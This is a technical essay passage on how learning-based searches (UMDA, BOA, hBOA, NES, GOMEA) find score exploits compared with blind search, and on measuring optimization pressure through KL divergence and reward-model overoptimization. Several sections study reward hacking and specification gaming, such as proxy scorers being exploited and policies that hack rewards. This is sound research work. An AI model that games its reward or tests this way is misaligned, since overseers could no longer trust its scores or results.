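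Pelikan's *Probabilistic Model-Building Genetic Algorithms* gives an example with five switches. Selection keeps the rows 11001 and 10101, from which UMDA estimates each switch's probability of being on as 1.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.0 and 1.0. In both selected rows, exactly one of the second and third switches is on, but separate probabilities can't represent that. Half of the new rows will have both switches on or both off, and those may be the combinations that score badly. So although UMDA fits a distribution to good candidates, it captures no more about linkage than blind mutation does. *Trap functions* mislead it completely, because turning each switch off seems to improve the score until the whole group is on.

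The fourth probability is now 0, so that switch can never turn on again. This can happen by chance even to a switch that has no effect on the score, because its probability drifts between generations until it reaches 0 or 1. Krejca and Witt call this *genetic drift*. Drift could permanently turn off a switch that an exploit needs before the search has found the others. The usual precaution is to keep every probability between 1/n and 1 − 1/n. A larger population or a smaller ρ also slows the drift.

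### Pairwise models

The next step is to let each switch depend on one other. In MIMIC, the dependencies form a chain. COMIT arranges them in a tree, and BMDA allows several separate trees. To decide which switches to connect, COMIT measures the *mutual information* of each pair, which is how much knowing one switch tells you about the other:

I(X, Y) = Σ P(x, y) log[P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The sum runs over the four combinations of on and off. It is 0 if the switches are independent. For the second and third switches in Pelikan's example, it is 1 bit, the maximum, because each determines the other. COMIT then builds the tree with the largest total mutual information. Its model would store the rule that the third switch is on exactly when the second is off, and every new row would follow that rule.

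Pairwise models miss dependencies that appear only in groups of three or more variables. Suppose a candidate is good when an even number of its three switches are on: 000, 011, 101 and 110. Across these candidates, each switch is on half the time and each pair of switches takes all four combinations equally often, so the mutual information between any two switches is 0. A tree model fitted to these candidates would produce all eight combinations equally often. CMA-ES has a similar limitation because C stores only pairwise covariances.

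### Bayesian networks

The Bayesian optimization algorithm (BOA), which Pelikan, Goldberg and Cantú-Paz introduced in 1998, lets a switch depend on several others. Its model is a *Bayesian network*, a graph with an arrow from each switch to those that depend on it. The arrows can't form a loop. *Transfer Learning, Soft Distance-Based Bias, and the Hierarchical BOA* (2012) gives the probability of a whole row as

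p(X_1, …, X_n) = p(X_1 | Π_1) × … × p(X_n | Π_n)

where Π_i stands for the *parents* of switch i, the switches with arrows pointing to it.

To follow one cycle, suppose BOA starts with 8,000 random rows of 20 switches. A row is an exploit if switches 3, 7 and 12 are all on. Exploits score higher than the other rows, which all score the same.

About 1,000 rows have all three switches on. BOA selects the best 4,000 rows, which include all of these and about 3,000 chosen at random from the rest.

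BOA learns the network by starting with no arrows and repeatedly making the single change (adding, removing or reversing an arrow) that most improves a measure of fit, which penalizes complicated networks. It stops when no change improves the measure. In the selected rows, switch 7 is on 62.5 percent of the time when switch 3 is on and 50 percent of the time when it is off, so BOA can connect them. Switch 12 is on 70 percent of the time when switches 3 and 7 are both on and 50 percent of the time otherwise, so BOA can draw arrows to it from both.

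To sample a candidate, BOA sets switch 3 first, then switch 7 given the value of switch 3, then switch 12 given both. The other switches are independent in this example.

**Replace.** The new rows replace some or all of the old population, and the cycle begins again.

Different ways of making new rows from the same 4,000 parents preserve the exploit to different degrees. The figures below are expected values.

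| How the search makes new rows | New rows with all three switches on |
|---|---|
| Random, as at the start | 12.5% |
| Independent probabilities (UMDA) | 18.7% |
| Blind crossover, each switch from either of two parents | 21.6% |
| Pairwise chain, 3 → 7 → 12 | 22.3% |
| Bayesian network | 25.0% |

The network reproduces the exploit exactly as often as it occurs among the parents. If BOA replaces the whole population every cycle, the exploit's share doubles each time, and after two more cycles every row is an exploit. UMDA does worse than blind crossover here, because crossover sometimes copies all three switches from the same parent.

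None of these methods finds the exploit sooner in this example, because one in eight random rows already has it. Learning affects how fast the exploit spreads through the population. A search that learns could therefore fill its population with exploits sooner even if it takes just as long to find the first one.

BOA also needs enough rows to learn the network. With 800 rows at the start instead of 8,000, the link among all three switches would no longer outweigh the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, one of the measures Pelikan lists. Pelikan estimates in *Practical, Robust, and Scalable Black-Box Optimization with BOA and hBOA* that the population has to grow slightly faster than the number of switches for BOA to learn an adequate network. If k switches depend on each other, the population also has to grow in proportion to 2^k so that every combination appears often enough at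 the start.

A Bayesian network can represent any pattern of dependencies if it has enough arrows, but BOA may not find the right ones. Krejca and Witt note that finding the best network is NP-hard, which is why BOA adds arrows greedily. In the example with an even number of switches on, two arrows into the third switch would capture the rule. Either arrow alone would not improve the network, so a greedy search would probably never add the first one.

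### Hierarchical BOA

Networks with many arrows need large probability tables. A switch with ten parents needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' settings. Hierarchical BOA (hBOA), which Pelikan and Goldberg developed to solve problems on several levels, often needs fewer. It stores the probabilities in a decision tree, which can merge combinations that give the same probability. In one of Pelikan's examples, a switch has two parents, and the second parent matters only when the first is off, so the tree needs three probabilities instead of four. The reduction can be much larger with more parents, so hBOA can handle large blocks of switches as units and learn how the blocks depend on each other.

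hBOA also changes the last part of the cycle. It compares each new row with the most similar row in a random sample of the old population, and the new row replaces that one only if it scores better. This keeps different kinds of solution alive for longer. A population in which an exploit has appeared may thus still contain honest solutions, although the exploit will come out on top if the experimenter simply takes the highest score.

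### Natural evolution strategies

CMA-ES and the EDAs change their distributions by rules that their inventors designed for each part. Natural evolution strategies (NES) derive the whole update from one aim, which is to raise the average score of the candidates that the distribution produces. Wierstra and colleagues write this average as

J(θ) = E[f(z)], with z drawn from π(z | θ)

where f is the score, z is a candidate, π is the search distribution and θ stands for its parameters. For a Gaussian these are the mean and the covariance matrix. NES improves θ by following the gradient of J, the direction in which the average score rises fastest.

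The search can't differentiate f, since it sees only scores, but it knows the formula for π. That is enough to estimate the gradient from λ samples:

∇J ≈ (1/λ) × [f(z_1) ∇ log π(z_1 | θ) + … + f(z_λ) ∇ log π(z_λ | θ)]

Each ∇ log π(z | θ) is the change in θ that would make the candidate z more likely, and the formula weights it by the candidate's score. Suppose the search samples from a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and draws +1, which scores 3, and −1, which scores 1. The gradient for the mean is then (3 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/2 = 1, so the mean moves up.

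Following this gradient directly is unstable. In one dimension, the gradient with respect to the mean typically has a size proportional to 1/σ, so updates grow as the search narrows in on a solution, when they should shrink. NES instead uses the *natural gradient*, which gives the direction of change in θ that raises J most for a given small KL divergence, a measure of how much the new distribution differs from the old one. This direction is F⁻¹∇J, where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter. The size of an update then depends on how much the distribution changes, regardless of how its parameters are written.

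For a full Gaussian, this gives almost the same algorithm as CMA-ES. Wierstra and colleagues show that their covariance update nearly matches the rank-μ update, and *Natural Gradient Interpretation of Rank-One Update in CMA-ES* (2024) extends the natural-gradient interpretation to the rank-one update. Wierstra and colleagues also replace the raw scores with weights based on rank, so in their version, as in CMA-ES, an enormous score has no more influence than its rank gives it. The simpler evolution strategies for language models also follow an estimated gradient of the average score, but they use a round Gaussian and usually don't change its shape.

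Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a gradient with the same formula as an evolution strategy. They usually apply it to the probabilities of an agent's individual actions, whereas an evolution strategy applies it to the probabilities of whole sets of parameters.

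## When learned correlations shorten the path to an exploit

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all searches perform equally well when averaged over all possible objectives, with the same weight on each. This result is called the *no-free-lunch theorem*. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), it requires a finite set of candidates and a finite set of scores. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) adds that a search must never evaluate the same candidate twice.

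A machine with two switches shows why the theorem holds. It has four settings, and if each setting scores either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible objectives. After a search has tried two settings, four objectives still fit the scores. Each untried setting scores 1 in two of those four, so no rule for choosing the next setting can do better than a coin flip.

A search benefits from learning only if the scores it has seen carry information about candidates it hasn't tried and its model can represent that information. Most real objectives probably meet the first condition. In Sims's simulator, a slightly taller creature scores about as well as the original, whereas under a typical objective among those the no-free-lunch theorem averages over, the two scores would be unrelated. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* works out which distributions of objectives satisfy the theorem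 and concludes that we can't expect to encounter such distributions in practice. The second condition depends on the model; a pairwise model, for example, can't represent a rule about whether an even number of three switches are on.

The theorem applies equally to exploits and intended solutions, so nobody can prove that learning linkage speeds up exploits in general. Whether it does depends on what the particular exploit requires.

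### Five switches out of 50

A row of 50 switches starts with all of them off. Each switch that is on subtracts 2 points, but having switches 1 to 5 all on adds 11. The row scores 0 with every switch off and 1 with only those five on. Every other setting scores below 0. Suppose the setting that scores 1 is an exploit.

Starting from all zeros, the (1+1) EA rejects every changed copy except the exploit, so it has to flip the five switches together and leave the other 45 alone. At a mutation rate of 1/50, this takes about 780 million evaluations on average. A search that treats the five switches as a block can leave the other 45 off and pick one of the block's 32 settings at random, which takes 32 evaluations on average.

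Not all of this gap is due to linkage.

| Search | Average evaluations to reach the exploit |
|---|---|
| Draw whole rows at random | 1.1 quadrillion |
| (1+1) EA from all zeros, mutation rate 1/50 | 780 million |
| (1+1) EA from all zeros, mutation rate 5/50 | 11.5 million |
| Turn on five randomly chosen switches | 2.1 million |
| Sample the right five as a block | 32 |

The figure of 32 also leaves out the evaluations needed to learn the block. *Designing Competent Mutation Operators via Probabilistic Model Building of Neighborhoods* (Sastry and Goldberg, 2004) tests a search that learns the blocks from a random population and then tries every setting of each one. With ten blocks of five switches, trying the settings takes only 310 evaluations. How the total number of evaluations grows depends mainly on how large a population the search needs to identify the blocks.

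In the example with 50 switches, BOA could learn the block from random rows, because any row with the five switches on gets the bonus. But only about 3 percent of random rows have all five on, and selecting the better half of the population raises this to only 5 percent. By a rough calculation with the Bayesian information criterion, BOA needs about 18,000 rows before the improvement in fit from linking two of the five switches outweighs the penalty for adding the link. Learning the block therefore takes several hundred times as many rows as using it, though the total is still far below 780 million.

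But a blind search that starts from random rows does about as well. One random row in 32 already has all five switches on, and from there the (1+1) EA only has to turn the others off, one at a time. Another one run in 32 or so starts with four of the five on and gains the fifth before losing any of the four. So roughly one run in 16 succeeds, and a successful run takes around 500 evaluations. If the search restarts from a new random row whenever it gets stuck, it should find the exploit in roughly 10,000 evaluations, so most of the 780 million were needed because the search started with every switch off.

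Learning has a much clearer advantage when an exploit needs several blocks at once. If the exploit needed ten, only about one random start in a trillion would lead to all of them.

### Many blocks at once

Researchers study this case with *concatenated trap functions*. They divide the row into blocks, usually of four or five switches, and give the search no information about where the blocks are. In the version with five, a block scores 5 if all its switches are on. Otherwise it scores 4 minus the number that are on, so a block with no switches on scores 4 and a block with four on scores 0. The row's score is the sum of its blocks' scores.

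Partial information about a block misleads the search into favoring switches that are off. Averaged over all settings of the other four switches, a block scores 2 with a given switch off and 1.375 with it on. The same happens with groups of four, where the block averages 3.5 with all four off and 2.5 with all four on. Turning the switches on looks better only when the search compares whole blocks. In *Fitness Inheritance in the Bayesian Optimization Algorithm*, Pelikan and Sastry (2004) conclude that UMDA and most crossover operators need exponentially many evaluations on such functions, which is as bad as blind search.

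Pelikan gives these growth rates for traps with blocks of five, where n is the total number of switches.

| Search | Growth in evaluations | Increase from 50 to 100 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the blocks from the start | n log n | 2.4 times |
| BOA | n^1.55 to n² | 2.9 to 4 times |
| Hill climber | n⁵ log n | 38 times |
| Simple genetic algorithm with uniform crossover | 2ⁿ | 10¹⁵ times |

One-point crossover cuts both parents at the same place and joins the pieces, instead of choosing each switch separately. It does better only if the switches in a block are close together.

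Measurements roughly agree with the rates for BOA. *iBOA* (Pelikan, Sastry and Goldberg, 2008) reports that the number of evaluations its algorithm needed grew as n^1.69 with blocks of four and n^2.04 with blocks of five. In the same paper, the compact genetic algorithm, which keeps one independent probability per switch, couldn't solve traps with 20 or more switches, even with extremely large populations. In Pelikan's plot for blocks of five, BOA needs roughly 100,000 to 500,000 evaluations for rows of 100 to 250 switches. The (1+1) EA would need tens of billions of evaluations for 100 switches.

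Hierarchical BOA (hBOA) can also solve *hierarchical traps*, in which finished blocks act as the switches of a larger trap, and the finished blocks of that trap act as the switches of a still larger one. Pelikan reports that the number of evaluations hBOA needed grew as about n^1.63 log n on rows of n = 27 to 729 switches. An exploit that needed several finished parts to fit together might have this structure.

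These counts make BOA look somewhat better than it would in practice. In the 2008 experiments, the researchers first searched for the smallest population that solved the problem in all ten runs, then averaged over successful runs. Someone facing a new objective wouldn't know that size. This may not matter much, since *Parameter-less hierarchical BOA* found that running without a preset population size increased the number of evaluations on hierarchical traps only by a constant factor.

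*Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm* (Qiao and Gallagher, 2024) proves a bound on the number of evaluations used by GOMEA, a related method that copies one group of switches at a time from another row and keeps the change if the score rises. For m blocks of k switches, the bound is a constant times m³2^k. The proof assumes the correct blocks are supplied, so it leaves out the work of learning them. The paper's bound for the (1+1) EA is a constant times (mk)^k ln m. For ten blocks of five switches, the two expressions come to 32,000 and 720 million before the constants.

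GOMEA gets its advantage from keeping finished blocks while it works on the others. Qiao and Gallagher also ran a genetic algorithm with ordinary crossover on six blocks of four. It found the best row in only about half its runs, even with every finished block present somewhere in its population and ten times GOMEA's run-time limit.

GOMEA can destroy finished blocks when it groups the wrong switches together. In one example, each block has three switches. A finished block (111) scores 3, an empty one (000) scores 2, and 011 scores 0. GOMEA treats two blocks as one group and replaces 111 011 with 000 000. This raises their combined score from 3 to 4, so GOMEA accepts the change and loses the finished block.

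*Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* describes traps as functions designed to defeat search by selection and recombination. These deliberately extreme cases show how large the advantage of learning linkage can be, but nobody seems to have measured how often real exploits resemble them.

### When independent probabilities are enough

Some deceptive objectives don't require a model of linkage. *On the Limitations of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm to Deception* (Lehre and Nguyen, 2019) introduced one called Deceptive Leading Blocks, which scores a row of switches in pairs from left to right. Each pair with both switches on scores 2, until the first pair with a switch off. That pair scores 1 if both switches are off and 0 if only one is, and later pairs don't count.

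Lehre and Nguyen proved that several simple evolutionary algorithms solve the Deceptive Leading Blocks problem on n bits in at most about n³ evaluations. They also proved that UMDA, which models each bit independently, takes time exponential in the number of samples it selects per generation if it selects at least 1.4 percent of them. They saw this as an inherent limitation of models that ignore dependencies between variables.

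Doerr and Krejca (2020), in *The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm Copes Well With Deception and Epistasis*, traced the problem to populations that were too small. When μ, the number of individuals selected each generation, is on the order of n log n and selection is strong enough, UMDA almost always succeeds within a constant multiple of n² log n evaluations. The (1+1) EA needs about 0.43n³ evaluations on average.

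In a large population, UMDA's probabilities for later pairs stay near one half because those pairs don't affect selection yet. When a pair starts to affect selection, both of its switches are on in about a quarter of the rows that have finished the earlier pairs. UMDA selects those rows and soon raises both probabilities almost to 1. The (1+1) EA has only one row. If both switches in the next pair are off, it has to flip them together, which takes at least n² evaluations on average.

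Doerr and Krejca also tested MIMIC, a pairwise model. The number of evaluations it needed grew as n^2.31, compared with n^2.30 for UMDA, so learning which variables are linked made little difference even on a function built from pairs. Both algorithms need fairly long rows before they beat blind search. With 100 switches, for example, MIMIC took about 600,000 evaluations, while the formula for the (1+1) EA gives about 430,000.

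Some theorems apply only to extremely long rows of switches. Doerr and Krejca cite a proof that, on a row of n switches, the compact genetic algorithm crosses the gap in a jump function with no extra running time if the gap is smaller than (ln n)/20. A gap of two switches meets that condition only if the row has more than 10¹⁷ switches.

### Where learning fails

Suppose the exploit with 50 switches now gives the bonus only if the other 45 are off. Only the exploit row shows that the five belong together. Among all other rows, those with more switches off score higher. If UMDA keeps its probabilities between 1/50 and 49/50, it eventually turns each switch on with probability 1/50, and from then on its expected wait is the same as the (1+1) EA's, 780 million evaluations. Without such limits, BOA will probably stop turning the switches on, and then it can never find the exploit.

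A search can also learn the wrong structure. In *Bayesian Optimization Algorithm, Population Sizing, and Time to Convergence*, Pelikan, Goldberg and Cantú-Paz (2000) ran BOA on a deceptive function with 297 switches in blocks of three. The share of correct blocks rose with population size up to about 60 rows, fell to its lowest point at 500 and then rose again. With very few rows, the model was almost random and did little harm. With 500, it was stable enough to steer the search but still wrong, and it broke up blocks that had started out correct. Because BOA draws its next rows from the model, early mistakes reinforce themselves.

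Early loss of diversity produces a similar dip. Doerr and Krejca ran UMDA 100 times at each of several population sizes on Deceptive Leading Blocks with 300 switches, allowing 270 million evaluations per run. When UMDA selected 2, 4 or 8 rows per generation, every run succeeded, though slowly. Every run failed with 16 to 512 rows, some succeeded with 1,024, and almost all succeeded with 4,096. In the failing range, probabilities drifted to their lower limit before the pair mattered, then moved too slowly to recover. So a search that learns may reach an exploit later than a blind one because of a poor choice of population size.

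*Decomposable Problems, Niching, and Scalability of Multiobjective Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* describes searches that have to optimize two conflicting objectives, such as a trap and its mirror image. Even with better linkage learning, keeping enough different compromises between the objectives can take exponentially many evaluations.

### Exploit or intended solution first

Finding exploits faster doesn't by itself make a search more dangerous, because the same learning may also speed up the intended solution. Suppose each evaluation has a fixed chance of finding either one, and the average waits are T_E for the exploit and T_I for the intended solution. If both waits are long, the exploit comes first with probability of about

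T_I / (T_E + T_I)

Learning raises the chance that the exploit comes first only if it shortens T_E by a larger factor than T_I. Shortening both tenfold leaves that chance unchanged.

Another example is a row of 50 switches, all off at the start. Five "easy" switches each add a point when on. Five "locked" switches each subtract a point when on, until all five are on. The row then scores 10, and the locked switches alone determine what the design does. The other 40 switches each subtract a point when on throughout.

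We can compare the (1+1) EA with a search that treats the locked five as a block from the start. It spends half its evaluations on ordinary mutation and half on random settings of the block.

| Average evaluations to turn on | (1+1) EA | Search that knows the block |
|---|---|---|
| All five easy switches | at most 310 | at most 620 |
| All five locked switches | 310 million | 64 |

The wait is shorter with the (1+1) EA than the 780 million in the first example because a row with all five locked switches on scores so well that the search keeps it even if a few other switches flip at the same time.

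Blind search is safer when the easy switches give the intended solution and the locked ones give an exploit. It almost always finds the intended solution first, while search that has learned the block usually finds the exploit first. If the intended solution and the exploit are swapped, the numbers stay the same, but blind search gets stuck on the exploit and search that has learned the block gets past it.

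The order in which the search finds solutions matters most if people stop at the first acceptable one. If the search instead runs for a fixed number of evaluations and returns the highest-scoring solution, it returns an exploit whenever it finds one within that limit that outscores everything else. With 100,000 evaluations, the (1+1) EA would turn on the locked five in about one run in 3,100, while the search that uses the block structure would do so in almost every run.

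The time needed to learn the block also affects which solution a search finds first. Learning it during the run could take many thousands of evaluations, and by then the search will probably have found the easy solution. A search that reuses what was learned in an earlier run has the advantage from the first evaluation.

Real exploits probably include both easy ones, which need a single change, and locked ones, which need several changes at once. Most of GenProg's passing patches needed only one change, whereas a correct repair may need several coordinated edits. Learning linkage could help find those repairs, but if both patches pass every test, the correct one scores no higher. Sims's falling towers also look like an easy exploit, since walking needs limbs that move together. AlphaEvolve's redefined list looks more like a locked one. These are guesses from descriptions of the results, because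 nobody counted how many changes had to happen together.

An exploit may have an advantage if it scores unusually high, as Krcah's toppling creatures did. A larger bonus makes linkage easier to learn because more of the rows that contain the whole block survive selection. If the bonus in the first example with 50 switches were large enough for all of these rows to survive, BOA would need about 7,500 rows to detect the first link instead of 18,000. A still larger bonus wouldn't reduce that number further.

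## How much optimization pressure each kind of search applies

Counting the evaluations a search needs to reach an exploit requires knowing the exploit in advance. A learned scorer may have thousands of small errors that nobody has listed, so researchers who study such scorers usually measure optimization pressure instead and track how the true score changes as the pressure grows.

### KL divergence

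The usual measure is the KL divergence between p, the distribution the candidates came from at the start, and q, the distribution they come from after selection:

D(q ‖ p) = E[ln(q(x) / p(x))], with x drawn from q

The ratio q(x)/p(x) is how many times more likely candidate x has become, and the formula averages the logarithm of this ratio over the candidates the search now produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

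*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally likely outcomes, 0 and 1, where 1 scores higher. A search that draws twice and keeps the better result returns 1 with probability 0.75. The outcome 1 is then 1.5 times as likely as in a single draw and 0 is half as likely, so the divergence is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or 0.13 nats. More draws raise the divergence towards ln 2 (0.69 nats) but never past it, because 1 can't become more than twice as likely.

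When a search keeps only the top quarter of a distribution, each candidate in that quarter becomes four times as likely, so the divergence is ln 4, or 1.39 nats (2 bits).

### Best-of-n

*Best-of-n* draws n candidates from a fixed distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. To find its divergence, replace each candidate's score by its rank u, the share of the distribution that scores lower. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at the start, and the highest of n ranks has density n u^(n−1). The average of ln u for that highest rank is −1/n, so the divergence is

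ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this comes to about 5.9 nats. Doubling n adds only about 0.69 nats, however large n already is.

The formula is exact if two draws never tie. But a language model can write the same answer twice, and Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is then only an upper bound, correcting a number of papers that had treated it as exact. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This error is negligible for long texts and moderate n, but it can be large when there are few possible answers. In the earlier example with three answers, keeping the best of 35 draws has a true divergence of 1.6 nats, whereas the formula gives 2.6. The formula's value keeps growing with n, but the true divergence can never exceed 3.9 nats because the rare answer had an initial probability of 0.02.

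### A search that refits its distribution

Suppose a search draws 100 candidates, keeps the top 25, and fits its search distribution to them so well that the next 100 are fresh draws from the top quarter of the original distribution. It then repeats the process, and each generation adds ln 4 nats to the divergence from the original distribution. After ten generations and 1,000 evaluations, every new candidate ranks in the top 1 in 1,048,576 (4^10) of that distribution, and the divergence is 13.9 nats. Best-of-n would need about 2.85 million draws to reach the same divergence.

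| Evaluations | Best-of-n (nats) | Ideal refitting (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 13.9 |
| 3,000 | 7.0 | 41.6 |

Best-of-n is ahead at first because it returns only its best candidate, while the last column describes a random draw from the fitted distribution.

All of this advantage depends on the refit, which is possible only if the scores seen so far carry information about untried candidates.

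Best-of-n is also a poor stand-in for blind mutation with selection. The (1+1) EA turns on every switch in a row of 100 in little more than 1,000 evaluations. A random row has a 1 in 2^100 chance of having them all on, so the algorithm has applied 69 nats of optimization pressure, five times as much as the ideal refitting search applies in about the same number of evaluations. The figure of 2.85 million therefore measures the gain from building on earlier selections, which blind mutation can also do by keeping its parent.

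### Why real searches fall short

A Gaussian EDA loses some optimization pressure because the top quarter of a Gaussian isn't Gaussian. If EMNA, the simple algorithm from Hansen's comparison, maximizes a single number starting from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the top quarter begins at 0.67. A Gaussian fitted to that quarter has a mean of 1.27 and a standard deviation of 0.49, so about 11 percent of its draws fall below 0.67. Its divergence from the starting distribution is 1.14 nats, compared with 1.39 for the exact top quarter.

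The loss grows with repetition. Ignoring sampling noise, after ten generations EMNA has narrowed its distribution to a tiny interval around 2.5. Its divergence from the starting distribution is 9.7 nats, mostly because of the narrowing. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of only 5.9 nats, yet it returns a candidate with a higher score, 3.2 on average.

The divergence lost by a model that leaves out linkage can be calculated exactly. If the switches in a row start out independent, the divergence of the selected rows is the sum of one part from the switches' separate probabilities and another from the dependence among them. UMDA keeps only the first part. In the BOA example with switches 3, 7 and 12, the selected rows have a divergence of 0.058 nats, of which UMDA keeps 0.031. In the example where an even number of three switches had to be on, selection produces 0.69 nats, and neither UMDA nor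 a pairwise model keeps any of it.

Having few samples is often a bigger problem. A covariance matrix fitted to 25 candidates has nonzero variance in at most 24 independent directions, so even in a space of 1,000 parameters, the next generation would vary only in those directions. CMA-ES avoids this by updating its covariance matrix slowly, but the matrix then lags behind the selected set.

Genetic drift adds KL divergence without any progress. Each irrelevant switch that drifts until it is always on adds 0.69 nats.

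A search can apply more optimization pressure than the ideal refitting search. Moving the mean of a Gaussian by s standard deviations without narrowing it gives a divergence of s²/2 nats, so ten equal steps in one direction produce a hundred times the divergence of one step. CMA-ES could increase the pressure even faster because it lengthens its steps on a steady slope.

### MacKay's estimates for evolving populations

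In 1999 David MacKay estimated how much information an evolving population can gain from selection. He found that the entire population gains up to roughly 1 bit per generation when mutation alone produces the variation. With recombination it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 10,000 bits, that is about 100 bits per generation, compared with at most about 1 from mutation alone.

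A row of 10,000 switches, scored by how many are on, shows where the difference comes from. In a random population of such rows, the scores have a standard deviation of 50, and the better half averages about 40 above the mean. Recombining the survivors keeps that average and restores much of the spread, so selection can make a similar gain in the next generation. Without recombination, selection uses up the spread and only mutation can restore it, but mutations are mostly harmful once most of the switches are on.

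MacKay assumed that every bit adds to fitness independently of the others, which is a poor description of real organisms and the opposite of a trap function. Watkins sets a similar condition in *Precision of adaptation*, where sexual evolution has a much higher capacity to take in information than asexual evolution but needs distributed genetic codes to use it.

Others have derived a limit from selection alone. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* repeats the argument that if two parents have 16 children and 2 survive, selection can supply at most 3 bits per generation. According to the post's addendum, a simple simulation with recombination did not match the post's result.

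MacKay's √G is still a rate for blind variation. If it holds for some objective, the baseline for a search that models linkage would have to be a population that recombines, because a comparison with mutation alone would credit learning with gains that crossover can produce without it.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

None of these figures involves the true score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how that score changes as pressure grows. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they replaced the humans with a "gold" *reward model*, a network with 6 billion parameters that scores answers. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, using either best-of-n or a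 reinforcement learning method called PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial language model, these curves fit the average gain R in gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve loses its whole gain at four times the KL where the score peaked, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

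The curves are averages over many questions, and the results for single questions are much less orderly. When the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge". The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, up from 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34, down from 0.48. The top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

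Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. A proxy may have learned to score longer answers higher, and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, each point gained on the proxy would still add half a point of true score on average, so the true score would keep rising. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the same pressure did less damage.

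PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. Best-of-n stays close to the initial model, whereas each PPO step starts where the last one ended. PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, much as it does for a Gaussian whose mean keeps moving in one direction. At equal proxy scores, the methods looked more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is unsuitable for comparing how much different algorithms optimize.

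These comparisons were made at equal KL and at equal proxy score, but not at equal numbers of evaluations, so they don't show which method does more damage for a given search effort. They still count against the idea that an optimizer that learns must do more harm per nat of KL, since PPO learns and best-of-n doesn't.

### Later work on the curves

Gao and colleagues treated the best-of-n KL formula as exact, but it is an upper bound. Best-of-n may therefore have used even less KL than they calculated, so correcting the estimate could only widen the difference from PPO. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also describes best-of-n as often outperforming reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at equal KL.

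The exact shape of the reinforcement learning curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the curve on methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well.

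The largest extension concerns how much pressure a proxy can bear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a proxy trained on M comparisons between answers. They prove that, whatever the optimizer, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization pressure can't raise this limit and may start to do harm.

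To test the dependence on M, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. This peak rose in line with √(ln M), even when they added enough noise to the preferences to change a third of the labels. For their smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation and ln M explained 99.0 percent, so that result hardly distinguishes the two.

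If the bound is roughly right, collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful optimization pressure by about 2.3 nats. Best-of-n would need ten times as many draws to apply that much more pressure, whereas the ideal refitting search would need only two more generations, or 200 evaluations. Collecting more data could keep pace with best-of-n, but hardly with a search whose pressure grows in proportion to its evaluations.

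The proof assumes that each answer's quality is an independent draw from a Gaussian. In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues imitated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring answers among the same 8,192, rather than training a language model against the proxy. They got the same pattern as with best-of-n, as one would expect when both methods choose from the same answers. Whether PPO would also follow the law is still unknown.

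### The same pressure, different harm

The same amount of search can give different results depending on the scorer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) applied best-of-n to three proxies trained on the same data, with n from 1 to 405, which gives a KL of up to 5 nats. Answers chosen with the standard proxy got the highest proxy scores of the three and the lowest gold scores.

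Hacking also depends on what the optimizer can carry over from one case to another. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares a policy that shares its parameters across prompts with one that learns each prompt separately. Over a range of conditions, the shared policy's hacking rate rose from 5 percent to 100 percent, and its accuracy fell from 93 percent to 0. The separate policy always hacked less than the model it started from. The structure learned through sharing suppressed hacking at one end of the range and amplified it at the other.

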